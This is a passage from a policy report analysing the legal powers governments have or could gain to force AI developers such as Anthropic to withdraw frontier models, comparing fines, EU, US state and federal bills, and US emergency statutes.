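Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of how large *F* would have to be. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.956 billion, or about $184 million a day. The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The cap on a fine in 2026 would therefore depend on revenue in 2025. Anthropic took in $1.2 billion in the first half of that year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Sacra estimates that sales had reached an annual rate of $9 billion by December, so if they rose steadily, the second half brought in at most $4.5 billion. Revenue for the year would then be at most $5.7 billion, which limits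 the fine to $171 million.

The maximum fine would therefore equal about 22 hours of Anthropic's current revenue. For a company with steady sales, 3% of a year's turnover is 11 days of revenue; Anthropic's figure is lower entirely because its revenue has grown. The maximum fine could be larger if the regulator took longer to decide. If the decision came in 2027 and revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matched the third, turnover for the preceding year would be about $50 billion and the maximum fine $1.5 billion, or eight days of revenue.

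Now suppose that a withdrawal lasts two weeks and costs Anthropic a quarter of its revenue, because some customers make do with its older models. That is $46 million a day, or $645 million in all. Leaving *K* and *S* aside for the moment, the fine needed to outweigh this loss depends on how likely the company is to pay it:

| Chance of paying the fine | Fine needed | As a share of 2025 turnover | As a share of 2026 turnover |
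|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $645 million | 11% | 1.3% |
| 50% | $1.29 billion | 23% | 2.6% |
| 25% | $2.58 billion | 45% | 5.1% |

For a company growing this fast, the choice of turnover year matters more than the percentage. A 3% ceiling is too low in every row if the law uses 2025 turnover, but high enough in the first two rows if it uses 2026 turnover.

The loss could be much larger if the withdrawal also drove customers away. Losing 5% of its business for a year would cost Anthropic another $3.4 billion, five times as much as the shutdown itself. Only a few customers would have to leave, because the five largest account for about a quarter of the company's revenue, as Nolan reports. A fine would then have to reach about 8% of 2026 turnover to match the combined loss, even if the company was certain to pay it.

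Some of the factors the table leaves out favor compliance. A developer saves some computing costs while a model is offline. A bank or hospital may also drop a supplier that keeps running a model in defiance of a safety order, which would make *S* large. And many companies obey the law without making this calculation. Anthropic took its models offline within hours of the June directive, but its managers had to consider prison as well as a fine, because willful breaches of US export controls can carry prison sentences.

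A legislature that wanted developers to comply reliably would probably set a penalty for each day of refusal, tied to current revenue, rather than a single fine based on last year's sales. A daily penalty grows with what the developer gains by refusing. In the example, with an even chance of having to pay, it would need to exceed $92 million a day. Clear legal authority and quick decisions also help by raising *q*, the chance of having to pay, and doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling the fine.

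The law could also bind the cloud companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an order to those three would cut off many customers even if Anthropic refused. But these companies also compete with Anthropic, so they might comply too readily.

### Who is asking for binding powers

Within hours of one another on November 30, 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected their statements in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, and their proposals differ. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's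 AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation." By VandeHei and Allen's account, only Amodei's statement specifies a government power to block a model.

Amodei sets out five principles for a law, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
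- Government testers or licensed private ones would examine the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
- A developer would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days and has started with 14 at Anthropic.
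- A model whose capabilities crossed a set threshold without matching gains in safety could not go into training or use.

Amodei justifies compulsion briefly: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

These principles mostly concern what happens before a release. In June, Amodei had addressed withdrawal itself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that regulators should have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it fails high safety standards. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would need protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The narrow scope guards against abuse, but it would leave out a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice to millions of people. For such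 harms, officials would still have to ask the developer to withdraw the model or find another law that applies.

Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit just by showing that it had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. This position concerns people whom a model has harmed, and does not settle whether customers could sue over a withdrawal that the law required (the *K* in the calculation above).

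Washington has been slow to respond. Amodei's first essay came out on September 12, and within days an ABC News headline described Trump and Congress as "not rushing to act" (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen still reported no new laws, although members of Congress had put forward bills that included some of these powers.

### The charge of regulatory capture

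David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has been the most prominent critic. In September he called fears about AI a developing "panic" and said safety was up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the established companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large developer with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while companies that make many small custom models cannot.

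Amodei would limit the law to frontier models, which answers much of this objection because a startup adapting a small model would be exempt. But the law would then also exempt smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these models. A legislature has to choose between covering them, which would impose the costs Sacks describes, and leaving them out.

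Sacks' argument is stronger against audits and embedded evaluators than against a duty to withdraw. A company pays for an evaluator every year but pays for a withdrawal only if an order arrives. Until then, its only costs are keeping a contact available by phone and occasionally rehearsing a withdrawal, which a small developer could afford.

A duty to withdraw creates a different risk of capture, because a company can try to use it against a competitor. Amazon, whose report led to the June directive, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, though nothing public shows that it wanted a ban. But an office that could order withdrawals would receive reports from many companies with something to gain, so it would need to test their findings itself before acting on them.

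### Lawsuits, literal compliance and silence

A company can challenge a binding order in court, and delay can be very profitable. In the example above, each day that Anthropic kept its model on sale would be worth $46 million, so a court that suspended the order for a month would save the company about $1.4 billion, far more than any legal fees. Unless the law requires companies to comply first and argue afterward, a developer with a plausible case would have a strong financial reason to sue. But if the officials turn out to be wrong, a company that complied first has lost two weeks of sales for nothing, so the law should at least guarantee it a hearing within days.

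Companies may also do exactly what an order requires and no more. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users in June, it could have obeyed the directive in full and left the flaw in its safeguards open to every American. An order that describes the hazard and requires the developer to show that it is gone would be harder to satisfy without fixing the problem. Voluntary cooperation still has an advantage, because finding a narrow repair takes inventive engineers who want to find one, and an order can't make them inventive.

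The loss of candor is harder to answer. Suppose a developer finds a fault and estimates a one-in-five chance that reporting it will lead to the $645 million withdrawal. Reporting then costs it $129 million on average. If it hides the fault and officials find out, it faces the same risk of withdrawal plus a penalty for hiding. If officials discover only one hidden fault in ten, that penalty must be about $1.2 billion before reporting becomes cheaper. If they discover eight in ten, about $32 million is enough.

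Amodei's embedded evaluators would raise the rate of discovery, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Legal duties alone can also lead companies to disclose awkward facts. US law punishes misleading omissions in a prospectus, and Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its policies.

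However, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that set off the June dispute, and neither a reporting duty on Anthropic nor an evaluator in its offices would have covered them. Whether outsiders report the next jailbreak they find will still depend partly on their guess about how officials will respond.

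## What current laws and bills require

Some governments already have binding powers to take AI models out of use. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, and Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service. The American states with laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but give no official the power to switch a model off. Several bills in Congress would create such a power, though none has passed. Five existing laws and the most detailed federal bill compare as follows:

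| Law or bill | Who may act | Finding needed | Speed | Maximum penalty | Appeal | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline; the company normally has at least 10 working days to respond first | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU courts | Withdrawal from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Breach of a publishing or reporting duty, or of the developer's own safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | State courts | Reporting |
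| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Breach of a publishing or reporting duty | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State courts | Reporting |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of the act | No deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Administrative appeal, then courts | An end to the breach |
| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Regulator sets the deadline | Penalties under other laws | Administrative appeal, then courts | Suspension of the service |
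| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | US Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Takes effect on delivery | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Agency hearing, then federal court | Withdrawal |

### The European Commission's power over models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them, and the Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider, the act's term for a developer, comply with its duties under the act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to withdraw a model is in effect an order, because failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 is one of the grounds for a fine listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the penalty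 article.

Withdrawal is the strongest measure the Commission can demand, but it has the loosest written condition. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after a formal evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The withdrawal clause adds no such test to the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme response to noncompliance or a serious systemic risk. The act's preamble, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, lists it among the ways to enforce compliance. EU courts would probably expect a similar basis for withdrawal, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. A provider that had met all its duties could argue that the Commission had no grounds to act.

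For AI products, the act uses "withdraw" to mean stopping further supply and "recall" to mean disabling what customers already have. If the same meanings apply to models, a withdrawal might leave existing customers connected, and the Commission would also need to ask for a recall to disconnect them.

The law allows the Commission to act quickly. The Commission must normally give a provider at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, under a rule the act borrows from EU product safety law. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider afterward. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the measure.

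Punishing a refusal takes longer because the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the whole fine rather than setting a rate for each day of refusal. That cap is so low for a company growing as fast as Anthropic that the company's compliance would depend heavily on its respect for the law and its wish to keep doing business in Europe.

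### Making an offered commitment binding

Article 93 also lets the Commission turn a provider's promise into a legal duty. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

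If a developer offers to disable a model's hacking functions within a week, the Commission gets a narrow remedy from the people who know the model best, and the developer can keep selling the rest of its product. This works when both sides accept that there is a problem, so it would have achieved little in the first hours of the Fable 5 dispute, when Anthropic denied that the flaw was unusually dangerous.

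Such a commitment may be harder to enforce than to obtain. EU competition law has a similar procedure and expressly allows fines for companies that break their commitments. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine, but does not list breaking one as a separate offense. The Commission might have to treat the broken commitment as a breach of the act, or start again by requesting a measure.

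The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties on new models took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No withdrawal under Article 93 appears to have become public in the first four months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, in November 2025, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The withdrawal power remains in Article 93.

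A separate part of the act covers products such as chatbots. If a product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the act's rules, a national regulator can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The AI Office has this role when one company makes both the model and the product. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice might be easier to remove under the product rules than under Article 93, because officials would not have to show an EU-wide risk.

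### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can't respond by ordering the model's withdrawal.

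One provision could still require a withdrawal indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. If the framework promises that the company will take down a model above a certain level of risk, leaving the model available could break state law. California has thus given some legal force to the kind of promise companies made in Seoul. That force is modest because the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's current revenue. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

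The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. The final act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's and creates a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

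Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in all three states include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, which also influences federal proposals. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the state laws on frameworks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Requirements like these help officials learn about a dangerous model but do not give them the power to order its withdrawal, so they would have to ask the developer to withdraw it.

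SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and all modified versions under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down a customer's models.

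SB 1047 would have required developers to write down in advance when they would shut down a model, taking into account any disruption to critical infrastructure. Officials could not have triggered a shutdown on demand, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The bill would therefore have shortened the technical part of a withdrawal more than the dispute over whether to withdraw. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

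### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a breach of the act. The act's duties include telling users that they are dealing with AI and, for models trained with the most computing power, managing safety risks throughout the model's life. If a developer could comply only by taking the model offline, the order would in effect require a withdrawal. But the minister must find a breach before issuing an order, and a developer can meet every duty and still have a harmful model. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposed fines, and the fines are very small for frontier developers.

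Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers that find illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model to prevent more, and report the matter. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn it and order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If it refuses, or the breach is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

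China's rules restrict political content as well as dangerous content, so officials can suspend a chatbot for what it writes about the government. However, the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses only internally, even if it is more dangerous than any model on sale.

The United Kingdom has no AI-specific power to withdraw a model. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill giving ministers emergency powers over them. The closest proposal is the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025. As introduced, it would let a minister direct operators of essential services, including large data centers, to deal with threats to their networks that endanger national security. Such a direction might affect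 a model running in a British data center, but most frontier models run mainly on computers abroad.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the United States has no federal statute written for withdrawing AI models and that Trump's June order expanded only voluntary oversight. The FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a binding power. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill's July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

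The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. An order could therefore cover a model already on sale as well as one awaiting release. It could also apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing.

The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A medical chatbot that harmed thousands of people in separate incidents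 would not meet this definition.

The procedure would have two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a full technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

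The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes another route to an order. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess their safety measures. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. That is slow for an emergency, given that the White House acted against Fable 5 in about a day.

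If the bill had applied to the Fable 5 dispute, the government would have had to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", explain any fix that could end it and state the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic says it got less than that in June. But the controls lasted 18 days, and the bill would have let the government keep a model offline that long without finishing a hearing. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. At the $46 million a day in the earlier example, 45 days offline would cost Anthropic about $2.1 billion before it could bring any other legal challenge.

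It is less clear whether Fable 5 would have met the definition of catastrophic risk. One clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which favors Anthropic if GPT-5.5 could indeed find the same weaknesses. Another exempts information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt). GPT-5.5 would not count as such a source, which favors the government.

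The civil penalty of up to $10 million a day is also less than a quarter of the daily loss in the example, so a company that cared only about money might refuse. Refusing would be unwise, because willful violations could lead to 10 years in prison and a court would have to order compliance once the attorney general showed a breach. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer defy it, probably including cloud companies that kept the model running.

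### Limits on action outside the bill

The July bill would make these emergency orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A bipartisan group of four House members had already written to Howard Lutnick to ask for the legal basis for using export controls for this purpose, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

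An official who gave a different reason, such as espionage, could still use other laws. But within its scope, the clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a model. It might apply to an informal request like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, if officials made it because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then ask a court to declare the request unlawful, though a company too afraid of the government to refuse would probably be afraid to sue as well.

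The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so customers might lose access to a model for 45 days without learning why.

The office that would implement the bill may also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the July text does to set it up. The bill mentions a new Under Secretary for AI Security in its list of definitions and gives that official most of the rule-making work. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before finding an imminent risk, but would not need that official's agreement. A poorly staffed office would leave the Secretary dependent on evidence from developers, verifiers and competitors.

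These details may change. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

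### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and other bills

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to another release from Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a law would let the government block a release, but its effect on a model already in use would depend on whether officials could suspend or revoke approval when new evidence appears. Hashim and colleagues do not say whether the bill grants that power. Without it, officials who missed a fault before release would have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

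The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes emergency halting orders, which suggests the government could stop models already running, although the orders could be limited to development or planned releases. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would get this emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, the government could halt a model without the full system of standards and testing meant to inform the decision.

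Other members of Congress have proposed narrower shutdown powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill would also require companies to have a "kill switch", a readiness requirement like the one in SB 1047. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill that week, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill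 on Wednesday*, reported that there was no timetable for a vote on it or on two other Senate AI bills.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

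## The case for relying on existing US emergency powers

Congress may take years to pass a law on withdrawing AI models, but Trump has argued that the government can manage without one. In September 2026 he said it could already rein in AI threats with the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). That same week he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and pointed to the existing justice system (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). The left-leaning Center for American Progress had earlier argued that the White House could use the same act and emergency economic powers to address AI risks.

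This view has practical appeal because the statutes already exist, many of them carry criminal penalties, and Congress wrote them broadly enough to cover dangers it hadn't foreseen. But the experts Phillips cites warn that nobody has tested them on frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of eleven groups of legal powers, concludes that these powers could not support a full licensing system for AI. An emergency order against one model requires less legal authority than a licensing system, so each statute needs a separate look.

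### Priorities and allocations under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the military during the Korean War. Section 101 gives the government two main powers. It can issue a priority order, which a company must fill before its ordinary business, or an allocation order, which controls how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Priority orders are routine in military procurement, but allocation orders are rare.

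A priority order is a poor way to stop anything, because it works by putting one contract ahead of others. The government could try placing priority orders for all the computing capacity that runs the model, so that other customers, including any attackers, would lose access. On the earlier figures, two weeks of this would cost $645 million, and a judge might ask why the government had ordered a service it didn't intend to use.

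The allocation power is more promising. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Access to a hosted model is arguably a service, and a data center is a facility. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes the act's definition of national defense, which includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Official guidance on the act also mentions cyberattacks, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The Commerce Department's regulations describe a type of allocation order that can require a company to stop making an item or stop using a facility for a particular purpose.

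The government has issued such prohibitions before. In October 1951 it asked CBS to stop making color television sets, to save materials for the Korean War. CBS agreed, and the agency running the wartime controls then banned the production of color sets across the industry. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without permission, although the Institute for Law & AI dates the power's last use to the Cold War.

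A withdrawal order would also avoid the main weakness in the Pentagon's February 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act does not clearly let officials make a company supply a product it doesn't already sell. Anthropic could have argued that a version of its model without the usual restrictions was such a product. A company ordered to withdraw an existing model couldn't make that argument, because it would only have to switch the model off.

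The trouble is that both the television ban and the mask rule dealt with shortages. The government stopped one use of scarce goods so that they would be available for a more urgent one. When a model is helping criminals, the government doesn't need more of the model for itself; it wants nobody to have it. Several of the legal limits on allocation assume a shortage too:

- Under section 101, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense. Government lawyers could reply that this limit covers materials, and that access to a hosted model is a service.
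- Under the Commerce Department's regulations, officials can use allocation only when supply is too low to meet defense needs through priority orders, or when priority orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy.
- The same regulations forbid an allocation order that makes one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Taking one developer's best model offline could easily do that.

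Government lawyers could try to fit the order to these rules by basing it on the scarcity of computing capacity. The order could require a developer to switch the machines running the dangerous model to defensive work, such as helping hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their networks. The Institute for Law & AI considers a similar idea, in which officials order companies to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models, and calls it "unprecedentedly aggressive". The argument would be fairly strong if the defensive work really needed those machines. If it didn't, a judge would probably conclude that the order's real purpose was to shut the model down.

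The financial penalty for disobeying even a valid order would be small. The act's own maximum fine for willfully disobeying a section 101 order is $10,000, about five seconds of Anthropic's current revenue. The company's managers would care far more about a possible year in prison or an injunction.

An official may never need to find out whether allocation reaches this far. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, as saying that the mere availability of a possible power can be enough to get results by consultation. Officials seem to value this leverage. In November 2026 they considered using an emergency law to get Nvidia's chief executive reinstated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The law gave the president no say over a company's managers, but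 one official suggested that it could force Nvidia to shift production. When officials use an untested power this way, the developer can't tell what it is legally obliged to do, which is much the same problem as with an informal request.

### Demanding information under section 705

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a more modest power with a firmer legal basis. It lets officials demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect their records and premises. Although officials could not use it to order a withdrawal, they could use it to learn that a dangerous internal model exists, get the logs of a hosted one, or find out which customers a developer can block.

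President Biden relied on this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, especially powerful models. The companies had to describe their training runs and their protections for model weights, identify who held those weights, and report the results of red-team tests. Commerce had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, and no court decided whether Biden had exceeded his authority.

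The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued from the text and history of the Defense Production Act that Biden lacked the authority for parts of his AI order. Other critics objected that the act was about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found that objection legally dubious but conceded that the order was unusual. Officials had mostly used section 705 of the act for one-time surveys of defense industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994, whereas Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis". An urgent demand for facts about a single model looks more like the old surveys and should be easier to defend than Biden's order. The government could still make such a demand because Trump revoked the order, not the statute.

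### Powers that keep expiring

Sections 101 and 705 of the Defense Production Act were in force on December 5, 2026, but were due to expire six days later. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

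Another extension seems likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that lawmakers expected a further stopgap lasting into February or March. Two days later, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, still spoke of December 11 as the deadline and called the remaining time "an eternity" by congressional standards, according to Rainey (2026), in *Jeffries Says Government Shutdown Can Be Avoided*. A funding bill would renew the act only if Congress included a clause extending it, as it did in September. A separate bill would extend the act for five years and change some of its powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

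Most of the Defense Production Act could realistically lapse again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During the second, agencies could not award new contracts with priority ratings, although existing ones continued, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, including section 707 on liability and section 708 on voluntary agreements, but none of them lets officials stop a model.

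It is unclear whether a withdrawal order issued just before a lapse would remain binding. The act protects contracts and "other obligation[s]" already entered into, but a developer could argue that it never entered into an obligation and was therefore free to put the model back online.

Congress might also narrow section 101 when it renews the act. An amendment to the annual defense bill, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would cap the president's control over the civilian distribution of a material at one year, with a possible 180-day extension. That would hardly limit an emergency withdrawal, which should end long before then.

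### Sanctions and foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is better suited to stopping activity, because it lets the president block or prohibit many kinds of transactions once he declares a national emergency. Willful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. However, the threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

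In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA did not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling is less of an obstacle to a withdrawal order than to tariffs. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but it expressly lets the president "prohibit" transactions, and a ban on using a model is much closer to that.

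The exemption for informational materials is a bigger obstacle. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of information, directly or indirectly, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to every format. Two federal judges relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer would argue that a chatbot's written answers are information too. The government could respond that a model that writes and runs attack software is providing a hacking service. The exemption is more likely to cover a system that mostly answers questions than an agent that breaks into networks by itself.

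These limits would make a complete shutdown hard to order. The government would struggle to show a foreign interest in an American customer's use of an American model, and the exemption might protect some of what the developer sends abroad. Officials could claim that the model is partly foreign property because foreign investors own stakes in the leading developers. Judges would probably resist that theory, because it would let a president use IEEPA against almost any large American company.

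IEEPA is much stronger against the attackers themselves. Presidents have kept a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in force since 2015. Under that emergency, the Treasury can add foreign hackers to its sanctions list, and American companies then can't lawfully serve them. A developer would have to close the hackers' accounts while everyone else kept access. But the government first has to identify the hackers, and they may come back under false names.

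### Export controls on model weights

The United States briefly had an export rule specifically for frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Even if the rule had survived, it would have stopped a developer only from moving a hosted model's files to a foreign data center, not from letting foreign customers prompt the model.

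The June 2026 directive restricted foreigners' access. If a developer could tell foreign users from American ones, it could block only the foreigners, so the directive would not stop American attackers. Export controls also do very little about open-weight models because they generally don't apply to published software, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

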